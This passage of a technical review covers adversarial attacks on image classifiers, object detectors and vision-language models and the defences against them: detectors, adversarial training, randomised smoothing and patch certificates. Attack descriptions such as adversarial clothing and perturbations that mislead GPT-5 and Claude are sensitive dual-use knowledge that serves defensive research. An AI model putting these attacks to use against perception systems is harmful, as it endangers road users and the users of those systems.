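| Confidence | 99.4% | 97.2% | 99.9% |
| Energy, a score computed from all the logits | 99.3% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| Distance from normal activity | 100% | 97.0% | 99.7% |
| A classifier trained on activity | 98.0% | 98.6% | 100% |
| The verifier | 57.2% | 56.9% | 51.3% |

The older detectors did far worse than chance. On CIFAR-10, the distance-based detector had an AUC of 0.55 percent, meaning it almost always scored altered images as more normal than real photographs.

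The verifier's result passes Tramèr's check. On CIFAR-10, the missed attacks, the false alarms and the classifier's ordinary mistakes add up to about 70 percent, so the robust accuracy with detection is at least 30 percent at 8/255. That implies a classifier with 30 percent robust accuracy at 4/255, which is believable because it is well below the 79 percent already achieved. By the converse theorem, much better detectors should be possible in principle.

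Most of the verifier's resistance to attacks came from training on adaptive attacks. Without that training, 99.8 percent of attacks got past the verifier, compared with 53.8 percent for the full method in the same test. But the training covered only L∞ perturbations. When the researchers instead limited the L2 size of perturbations to 3.0, about 95 percent of attacks got through on the two datasets of small images, and 38 percent on STL-10.

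Picture size may partly explain this gap. Changing every value in a 32-by-32 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.7, so a limit of 3.0 allows a larger overall change than the verifier was trained on. At STL-10's full resolution of 96 by 96, the same change gives 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 allows a smaller overall change than 8/255 per value does.

### Finding and masking patches

A visible patch should be easier to find than a faint perturbation. Some programs look for areas with sharp contrasts or unusually complex detail and smooth them, cover them or fill them in from their surroundings. Others use a network trained to outline patches. A third approach leaves the image unchanged and limits unusually strong activity inside the object detector. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) says that a shortage of patch collections for testing has held back such defences.

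Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested how patch size affects a defence that limits strong activity, using patches that hide people from the Faster R-CNN detector. At the usual patch size, the undefended detector had an average precision of 37 percent. The defence raised this to at least 53 percent, even against adaptive patches, which are designed with the defence in mind. When the patches were 1.5 times as wide and high, the defence no longer helped against adaptive ones. It still worked well against non-adaptive patches, so a test using only those would not have revealed this failure.

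They then printed patterns on whole sets of clothes and filmed two people turning around in them. The table lists six of the nine defences they tested and how often Faster R-CNN failed to find the person with each one.

| Defence | Clothes designed for the undefended detector | Clothes designed for three versions of the detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Adversarial training | 5.5% | 64.8% |
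| Suppressing complex areas | 25.0% | 69.5% |
| Smoothing sharp contrasts | 28.1% | 82.8% |
| Finding complex areas and filling them in | 78.9% | 87.5% |
| Limiting strong activity | 95.3% | 98.4% |
| Outlining and removing patches with a trained network | 96.1% | 96.1% |

The sets of clothes were designed to fool three versions of the detector: the undefended one, the adversarially trained one and the one that limits strong activity. The other defences therefore didn't face an attack designed for them, yet they still failed most of the time. The network trained to outline patches didn't change the success rate of any set of clothes, probably because it had learned to find ordinary patches and didn't recognise clothing as one.

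The experiment involved only two people, and most of the defences worked better from the side, where the camera recorded less of the pattern. The results still suggest that these programs could fail on vehicle coverings, which can also be much larger than the patches they are designed to find. Even if a program outlined a covering perfectly, masking it would also remove most of the evidence of the vehicle underneath.

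### Comparing networks and sensors

A car already runs several networks on the same image, so comparing their results adds little cost. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compare an object detector with an instance segmentation network, which outlines each object separately. They count the objects that both networks find in the same place with the same label. If there are $m$ matches, and the networks find $n_1$ and $n_2$ objects, their consistency score comes to

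$$C = \frac{2m}{n_1+n_2}$$

If one network finds ten objects, the other finds eight and six match, their agreement score is 0.67. On road images altered with a perturbation budget of 16/255, all 30 pairs of networks had an AUC above 85 percent, and the best reached 99.9 percent. Perturbations often fooled both networks, but the two usually made different mistakes, so their agreement score still fell.

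Each attack in the main experiments targeted only one of the two networks, but an adaptive attacker would try to make both produce the same false result. The score also covers the whole image, which could make a small attack hard to detect. If a street contains ten objects and an attack hides one sign from one network, the score falls only from 1 to 0.95. Chen and colleagues report that their method detected a physical patch designed to hide traffic signs, but a lone sign on an empty road would be an easier case than a busy street.

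Software can also compare the camera images with data from a different kind of sensor. A laser scanner, for example, can show that there is nothing where the images seem to show a truck. It can't check whether a sign shows 30 or 80, because, as Chen and colleagues note, only cameras can read traffic signs, lane markings and the colours of traffic lights. Checking the similarity scores of stereo matches, as described earlier, can expose some false distances, but it can't check what is written on a sign either.

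Sensors can also disagree because their recordings come from slightly different moments. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes attacks that create this mismatch by delaying sensor data. A detector trained only on attack-free driving performed poorly against them, and the paper warns that such detectors may also fail in unfamiliar traffic or against adaptive attacks. It suggests checking the images against the vehicle's own motion sensors, and slowing down or keeping a greater distance when confidence is low.

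### Checking agreement over time

Real objects rarely appear, vanish or change class between one frame and the next. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) describes a check based on this for vehicles that share their laser-scanner data. The check compares two consecutive frames, dividing the number of objects found in both by the number found in either. Under three standard attacks, this ratio often fell well below 0.3, far lower than in normal driving. The attacks used standard settings, so the results don't show whether the check would work against an attacker who tried to keep the false objects consistent from frame to frame.

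Some attacks produce steady errors anyway. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) reports that patches misled three driving models for an average of 6.2 to 7.8 frames in a row. A rule that requires the same result in three to five consecutive frames would accept the false reading. *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) describes a fixed camouflage pattern whose appearance changes with the viewing angle. As the camera passes, the object detector's box moves gradually, as if the object were really moving, so a check for sudden jumps would probably miss the attack.

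*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that checks whether three overlapping camera views agree with each other and across two consecutive frames. Sahu and colleagues trained it to recognise blur caused by sound waves, coloured stripes caused by electromagnetic interference, and digitally added ghost objects. It correctly classified all 4,450 samples in a simulated test, but the test included only those three attacks, and the attackers didn't know about the detector. Sahu and colleagues argue that an attack designed to evade the detector would need sound or interference too precise to be practical. This argument doesn't apply to ghost objects, which the attacker adds directly to the image file.

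Waiting for several suspicious frames before raising an alarm can be dangerous. In a test on a simulated route, one driving system's score fell from 100 to 36 when blur affected only every eleventh frame. An alarm that required several bad frames in a row would never have gone off.

### Why rare attacks produce mostly false alarms

Laboratory tests usually contain about as many altered images as ordinary ones. In the test by Sahu and colleagues, 60 percent of the samples had been attacked. On real roads almost every frame is ordinary, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones.

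If a share $r$ of all frames is under attack, and the detector raises an alarm for a share $t$ of attacked frames and a share $f$ of ordinary ones, the probability that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{t\,r}{t\,r + f(1-r)}$$

Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting how many attacks a detector catches at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. At that rate, the 2026 verifier caught 22 to 29 percent of adaptive L∞ attacks. The example here uses 25 percent and an attack rate of one frame in 100,000, which is probably far too high for most roads. A camera that records 20 frames per second produces 10 million frames in about 139 hours.

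| | Frames | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Under attack | 100 | 25 |
| Ordinary | 9,999,900 | 99,999 |

About one alarm in 4,000 comes from a real attack. Even a detector that caught every attack would raise this to only about one in 1,000, because almost all the alarms come from ordinary frames. If 60 percent of the frames were under attack, as in the laboratory test, 97 percent of the same detector's alarms would be real.

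At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the car would have a false alarm every five seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 2.5 per million frames, or one every five or six hours of driving. Showing that a detector's rate is this low takes a very large test. Sahu and colleagues had no false alarms in 1,780 ordinary samples, but that result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.17 percent, or two false alarms a minute. The uncertainty is even greater because all the samples came from one simulated route.

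Combining frames reduces false alarms less than it would if they were independent, because consecutive frames show nearly the same scene. A strange shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger the next ones too. With independent false alarms at a rate of 1 percent per frame, three in a row would occur by chance only once in a million.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how the system responds to them. Emergency braking every five seconds would be more dangerous than most attacks, but slightly increasing the distance to the car ahead might be tolerable. A mapping service that processes 1,000 satellite images a day with a 1 percent false-alarm rate would have about ten false alarms a day, few enough for an analyst to check against older images.

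## Training and certifying networks to resist perturbations

Many researchers train networks to classify altered images correctly instead of trying to detect them. The main method is adversarial training, which generates images that fool the network throughout its training and trains it on them with the correct labels. Other researchers try to prove mathematically that no perturbation of a given size can change a network's classification.

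### Adversarial training as a min–max problem

Mądry and colleagues expressed the goal of adversarial training in one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's weights. In the inner part, the attacker finds the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most. In the outer part, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Ordinary training minimises only the loss on unaltered images.

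If the worst-case cross-entropy loss for an image is below 0.69, the network gives the right class more than 50 percent confidence under every perturbation within the budget, so none of them can change the label. But nobody can compute the exact worst-case loss for a large network. The trainer estimates it with projected gradient descent, which can miss the worst perturbation, so a low estimate suggests that the label will hold but does not guarantee it.

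For small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, one training step works like this:

1. The program draws a batch of labelled photographs and adds a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. It keeps the weights fixed and runs seven steps of projected gradient descent, moving each pixel value by up to two brightness steps at a time.
3. It computes the loss on the altered photographs, using their original labels.
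4. It keeps the altered photographs fixed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that loss.

Suppose the attack lowers the network's confidence that a photograph shows a truck from 90 to 20 percent. The loss rises from 0.11 to 1.61, and the fourth step changes the weights to raise the confidence again. The program then discards the perturbation and computes a new one the next time the photograph comes up, because the weights will have changed.

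The fourth step treats the perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies doing so if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on altered images still fell steadily.

They also found that the attack used in training has to be strong. When large perturbations were allowed, networks trained on one-step perturbations learned to handle only those and had no resistance to projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks trained against the strong attack gave every image the same label, even though they could learn to classify ordinary images. A robust network needs a more complicated class boundary because it has to keep a whole region around each image on the correct side.

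On CIFAR-10, their ordinary network classified 95.2 percent of unaltered photographs correctly, and their adversarially trained network classified 87.3 percent correctly. The adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8 percent under a 20-step attack, to 64.2 percent when the perturbations were made on a separately trained robust copy, and to 86.0 percent when they were made on an ordinary network. An outsider with only an ordinary substitute network would therefore have lowered its accuracy by just 1.3 percentage points.

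Adversarial training requires a lot of computation because every attack step adds another forward and backward pass through the network. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that the usual ten-step attack makes each training step require about nine times as much computation, which would turn a week of training into two months. To save time, some researchers start from a network that is already trained. An and colleagues, for example, adapted a network trained on street scenes to indoor floors using pairs of clean and altered images.

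### Defences that only hide the gradient

Many earlier defences seemed to work because they deprived the attacker of a useful gradient, but the adversarial examples still existed. Suppose software rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before the network receives the image. Most tiny changes to a pixel then have no effect, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The attacker can leave out the rounding when computing the gradient and include it when checking the network's answer. If a defence changes the image at random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

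Defensive distillation hid the gradient in the softmax step, and Carlini and Wagner defeated it by using the logits. In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine recent defences and found that seven relied on some form of gradient hiding. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly.

Researchers needed a standard test that didn't depend on how hard a defence's inventors tried to break it. In 2020, Croce and Hein published AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that choose their own step sizes, and a third looks for the smallest perturbation that works. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square areas at random and keeps the changes that help the attack. A network gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four. Redgrave and Czajka point out that Square Attack needs no gradients, so a defence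 that only hides its gradients is unlikely to score well. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that researchers still widely consider AutoAttack the most reliable test.

The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. On its CIFAR-10 list, four defences published in 2019 and 2020 score between 0 and 1.4 percent, about the same as a network with no defence. The method of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.0 percent, close to the 45.8 percent they originally reported.

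AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness, because it isn't designed for any particular defence. One network on the list scored 71.3 percent under AutoAttack, but 64.2 percent when researchers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from. MeanSparse, a method that smooths out small variations in a network's internal activity, scored 75.3 percent under AutoAttack and 73.1 percent under an attack adapted to it.

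### Leading scores and the loss of clean accuracy

The table shows the leading networks on four RobustBench lists, as of April 2026 for the first row and July 2026 for the others. The last column comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compared the robust networks on these lists with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small photographs, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger ones.

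| Images and budget | Leader's clean accuracy | Leader's robust accuracy | Average loss of clean accuracy, all robust networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points |

The last three leaders all use MeanSparse, and their scores come from AutoAttack alone. An adaptive attack might lower these scores by a few points, as one did on the first list.

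Bunzel had to use networks of similar, not identical, design to estimate about half of the losses. Counting only exact matches lowers the CIFAR-100 figure to 14.0 points and barely changes the others. Only two of the robust networks were more accurate on ordinary images than their counterparts, both by less than half a point.

Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' network on ordinary photographs from 4.8 to 12.7 percent, which is more than two and a half times as high. A vehicle using such a network would make these extra errors every day, even if no one ever attacked it. Accuracy probably falls because adversarial training stops a network from using features that are useful but fragile, as Redgrave and Czajka explain.

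### More data, computing and larger networks

According to Bunzel, the newest network on RobustBench dates from 2024, and the lists are incomplete. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a very large vision transformer on about a billion web images. It beat the previous ImageNet records by 11.4 points under L∞ attacks and 14.2 points under L2 attacks. The L∞ record had been about 60 percent, so the new network scored about 71 percent, well above the leader in the table.

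Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether such growth would eventually solve the problem on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated images, and fitted a formula to the results. For images as good as real ones, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains however large they become. The fitted value of $E$ corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90 percent.

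The formula also helped them find better combinations of network size and training data. A network with less than a third as many weights as the previous best scored about one point higher with the same amount of training computation, and a larger one reached the 73.7 percent in the table. Training their best network took over $10^{21}$ operations. They estimate that matching people would take about $10^{30}$, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024. The estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and assumes the training methods of 2024. It is better evidence that scaling up alone was inefficient than that human performance cannot be reached.

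The 90 percent limit might come from a fault in the test rather than in the networks. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that the best network had got wrong. They judged 727 of them invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. In 39 percent of the invalid images, most of the human labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is therefore sometimes enough to change what a 32-by-32-pixel image shows.

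Assuming people would have labelled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.5 percent, close to the predicted limit. Without the invalid images, the network's score rises to 79.5 percent and the estimate for people rises to 96.5 percent. The remaining gap is 17 points, so invalid images explain only part of the difference. The estimate for people is also based on three members of the research team, a very small and possibly biased sample.

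Larger training sets have less effect on networks that haven't had adversarial training. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 networks on changes with no limit on how much they altered the pixels, such as coloured geometric masks, weather effects and artistic versions of objects. The changes' success rate was 3.2 percentage points lower on networks with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower on networks with ten times as many weights. By their formula, going from the smallest training set (1.2 million images) to the largest (22 billion) would lower the success rate only from 36 to 23 percent. The best network, DINOv2-G, was trained on a smaller but carefully selected collection, and the changes fooled it 10.3 percent of the time. None of the changes had been computed against these particular networks,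 so the figures are a better measure of how the networks handle unusual pictures than of how they would withstand determined attackers.

### Large vision-language models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little support for the idea that vision-language models are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers because they learn from far more varied material. *SGHA-Attack* (2026) cites a 2025 paper that reports an attack success rate of over 90 percent against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1, commercial models whose internals are not public. The GeoThreat attack on overhead images also often misled GPT-5-mini.

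In October 2026, *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* presented altered images that misled GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 through their ordinary browser interfaces. In one example, three commercial models described a panda as a dog. These are selected examples, so they show that perturbations can still transfer to such models, but not how often. Stronger models were available by the end of 2026, and these tests don't show how vulnerable those models are.

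Success rates can vary more between models than between attacks. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) compares small open models under targeted attacks that pair images at random. At the larger budgets, the attack succeeded over 45 percent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B, but only about 2 percent of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at any budget. Phi-3.5-Vision may be more robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it, as happened with the defences that hid gradients. Testing the same model with a different attack would help show which.

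Developers can also apply adversarial training to vision-language models. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes using it twice, first when CLIP learns to match images with captions and again when LLaVA learns to follow instructions about images. The resulting models were more robust than earlier models with defenses and remained useful for general tasks.

### Certificates and randomised smoothing

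Unlike a failed attack, a certificate proves that no perturbation up to a certain size can change a network's answer for a particular image.

One way to certify robustness is to calculate, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value that each number in the network could reach under any allowed perturbation. If the lowest possible logit for the right class is above the highest possible logit for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed. RobustBench lists one CIFAR-10 network with such a guarantee. Its true robust accuracy must lie between the 32.2 percent that can be proven and the 32.6 percent measured with AutoAttack. But the network has only five layers and classifies only 44.7 percent of unperturbed photographs correctly. In larger networks, the calculated ranges usually grow too wide to prove anything.

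Randomised smoothing works with networks of any size. The software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and returns the label that the network gives most often. The noise follows a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ for each pixel value. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that this combined answer stays the same for any perturbation with an L2 size below

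$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here $p_A$ is the probability that the network gives a noisy copy the most common label, $p_B$ is the probability that it gives the second most common label, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If $p_B$ instead covers all labels other than the most common one, then $p_B = 1 - p_A$ and the formula becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$.

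The proof works because the noise blurs the difference between an image and its altered version. A perturbation of L2 size $d$ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $d$, but the old and new clouds still overlap. Even if the network responds to the move in the worst possible way, the share of copies with the original label can't fall below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

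This share stays above one half as long as $d$ is less than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. This holds regardless of the network's weights or layers.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the network labels 99 percent of the noisy copies "stop". Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A perturbation of this size, spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels, would change each value by only about three-quarters of a brightness step. Turning one black pixel white has an L2 size of 1.7, which is outside the certified radius.

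More noise gives a larger radius for the same $p_A$, but it also makes the image harder to recognise. When $\sigma$ is 0.5, each value typically changes by about 128 brightness steps. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified correct answers for 49 percent of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5.

The software also has to estimate $p_A$ from samples, so there is a small chance that a certificate is wrong. Showing with 99.9 percent confidence that $p_A$ is at least 0.99 takes 688 noisy copies that all get the same label. For a camera that records 20 frames per second, the network would have to run almost 14,000 times a second. Even if 100,000 copies all got the same label, the radius would rise only to about 1.9.

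### Certified defences against patches

A patch can change a few pixels completely, so an L2 radius is of little use against it. Certificates for patches rely on the patch covering only a small part of the picture. In Levine and Feizi's 2020 method, a network labels many narrow vertical bands of the picture separately, and the most common label becomes the prediction.

If a patch is $m$ pixels wide and each band is $b$ pixels wide, the patch can touch at most $m + b - 1$ bands. A picture 224 pixels wide produces 224 votes if one band starts at each column and the bands wrap round at the edge. If each band is 20 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide can touch at most 51 of them. Suppose "stop" gets 170 votes and "speed limit" gets 30. Even if the patch moved 51 votes from "stop" to "speed limit", "stop" would still win by 119 to 81. The certificate holds for any patch of this width, whatever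 it looks like and wherever it is, as long as the winner leads by more than 102 votes.

A single band contains little of the object, which limits accuracy. PatchCleanser, a 2021 method by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, covers parts of the picture instead. It uses a set of masks, at least one of which must hide the whole patch, and compares the network's labels under different masks. If the network labels the original picture correctly under every pair of masks, no patch of the assumed size can change the final answer. For a square patch covering 2 percent of the picture, the method reached 83.9 percent clean accuracy and 62.1 percent certified accuracy on ImageNet.

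That assumed patch size is a problem on a road because a patch on a sign takes up more of the picture as the car approaches. A patch that covers 2 percent of the picture from 40 metres away would cover 32 percent from 10 metres. A certificate for one patch also doesn't apply to several stickers in different places, or to a pattern that covers a whole vehicle.

### Changes outside the certificate

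A certificate for small pixel changes doesn't cover fog, because even light fog changes almost every pixel. If fog brightens each color value by 0.2 in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the L2 size of the change is about 78, or 67 times the radius in the smoothing example. Moving the camera slightly has a similar effect, since it can put a different part of the scene on every pixel. The new picture needs its own certificate, even if the sign in it looks the same to a driver.

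A certificate proves only that small pixel changes cannot alter a network's answer, so the answer can still be wrong. For example, a network can have a certificate for a photograph of mud that it has labelled "gravel". Stripes that mislead a pair of cameras cause errors even in unaltered images, and a certificate would not rule out these errors.

Adversarial training also generalises poorly to kinds of change it didn't include. Zimmerli and colleagues trained three networks on pictures covered with coloured geometric masks. The networks then resisted masks with new shapes, but not masks with new colours. Six people labelled masked pictures with over 93 percent accuracy, even with the most opaque masks. Zimmerli and colleagues also cite research in which changing only the hue and saturation of CIFAR-10 photographs cut networks' accuracy to below 10 percent.

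### Robust networks and human categories

Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations from adversarially trained networks can change what people see. In November 2026, in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested whether such networks also categorize things much as people do, using images on which robust networks disagreed.

They used four networks adversarially trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. Two were convolutional networks (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two were transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Under AutoAttack, their accuracy ranged from 42 to 62 percent. For each image, the researchers chose two of the networks, $f$ and $g$, and two classes, $A$ and $B$. They then searched for an image $x$ that minimised

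$$-\ln f(A \mid x) - \ln g(B \mid x)$$

This sum is close to zero only if one network is confident that the image shows, say, a lion while the other is confident that it shows a race car. The researchers adjusted the input to BigGAN, an image generator trained on ImageNet, so that the results contained object-like shapes. In earlier work, adjusting pixels directly had often produced patterns that people couldn't recognise. The search tried 22 variations at a time and kept refining the most promising ones. It used no gradients, so hidden gradients could not have affected it.

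The researchers used three images for each combination of the six possible pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, for a total of 1,008. They recruited 64 people online and excluded four for careless answers. The remaining 60 participants each judged 168 images, and exactly ten people judged each image. For each image, they chose between the two classes without a time limit and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing.

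The table shows how accurately the networks, and other participants, predicted a person's choice. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

| Predictor | Images | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Aimed at that network | 48.6–51.3% |
| Majority of the nine other people | The same images | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Aimed at two other networks | 64.6–72.0% |
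| 17 further robust networks | All 1,008 | 60.7–73.2% |
| One other person | All 1,008 | 81.3% on average |

In the first row, the four networks' scores have to average 50 percent whatever people choose, because the two networks behind an image always give opposite answers and every human choice agrees with exactly one of them. An individual network could still score far from 50 percent. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose choices followed the probabilities of one of the networks, that network predicted 85.5 to 87.9 percent of the choices. With real people, none of the four did clearly better than the others.

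Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the networks agreed with them only 45 to 55 percent of the time, so difficult images don't explain the low agreement. When people said they were certain, the networks predicted 48.0 to 52.6 percent of their choices, while the majority choice among other people predicted about 93 percent. On a measure that also took confidence into account, the two convolutional networks weakly matched people, but the transformers showed no clear match.

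The images aimed at other networks give a fairer idea of the general gap between networks and people. The four networks did clearly better than guessing on these images, so much of their failure in the first test came from weaknesses peculiar to each network. But they still did much worse than people. The 17 further networks, which were not used to make the images, agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time on average, 14 percentage points less than two people agreed with each other. All 1,008 images were chosen because robust networks disagreed about them, so the gap on ordinary photographs is probably much smaller.

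Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate link, but the result gives no reason to expect that networks ranked higher on the leaderboard will be closer to human judgement.

These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training keeps the answer stable only in a small region around each photograph. On a 224-by-224 picture, a budget of 4/255 allows an L2 change of at most 6.1, whereas two photographs in the collection that Gaziv and colleagues used were typically about 130 apart. The training does not directly determine where the boundary between classes should fall in the space between these regions. People often agree about images in that space, but two networks with equally good robustness scores can have boundaries in very different places.

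The experiment included no ordinary networks for comparison, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to make networks more human-like. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 study of handwritten digits and small photographs in which people tended to side with robust networks when these disagreed with ordinary ones. In the same study, classifiers that also learned what images of each class look like predicted people's choices better than those that learned only to tell the classes apart. Reznik and colleagues suggest that this kind of training might give networks more human-like boundaries, but nobody has yet tested it on their images.
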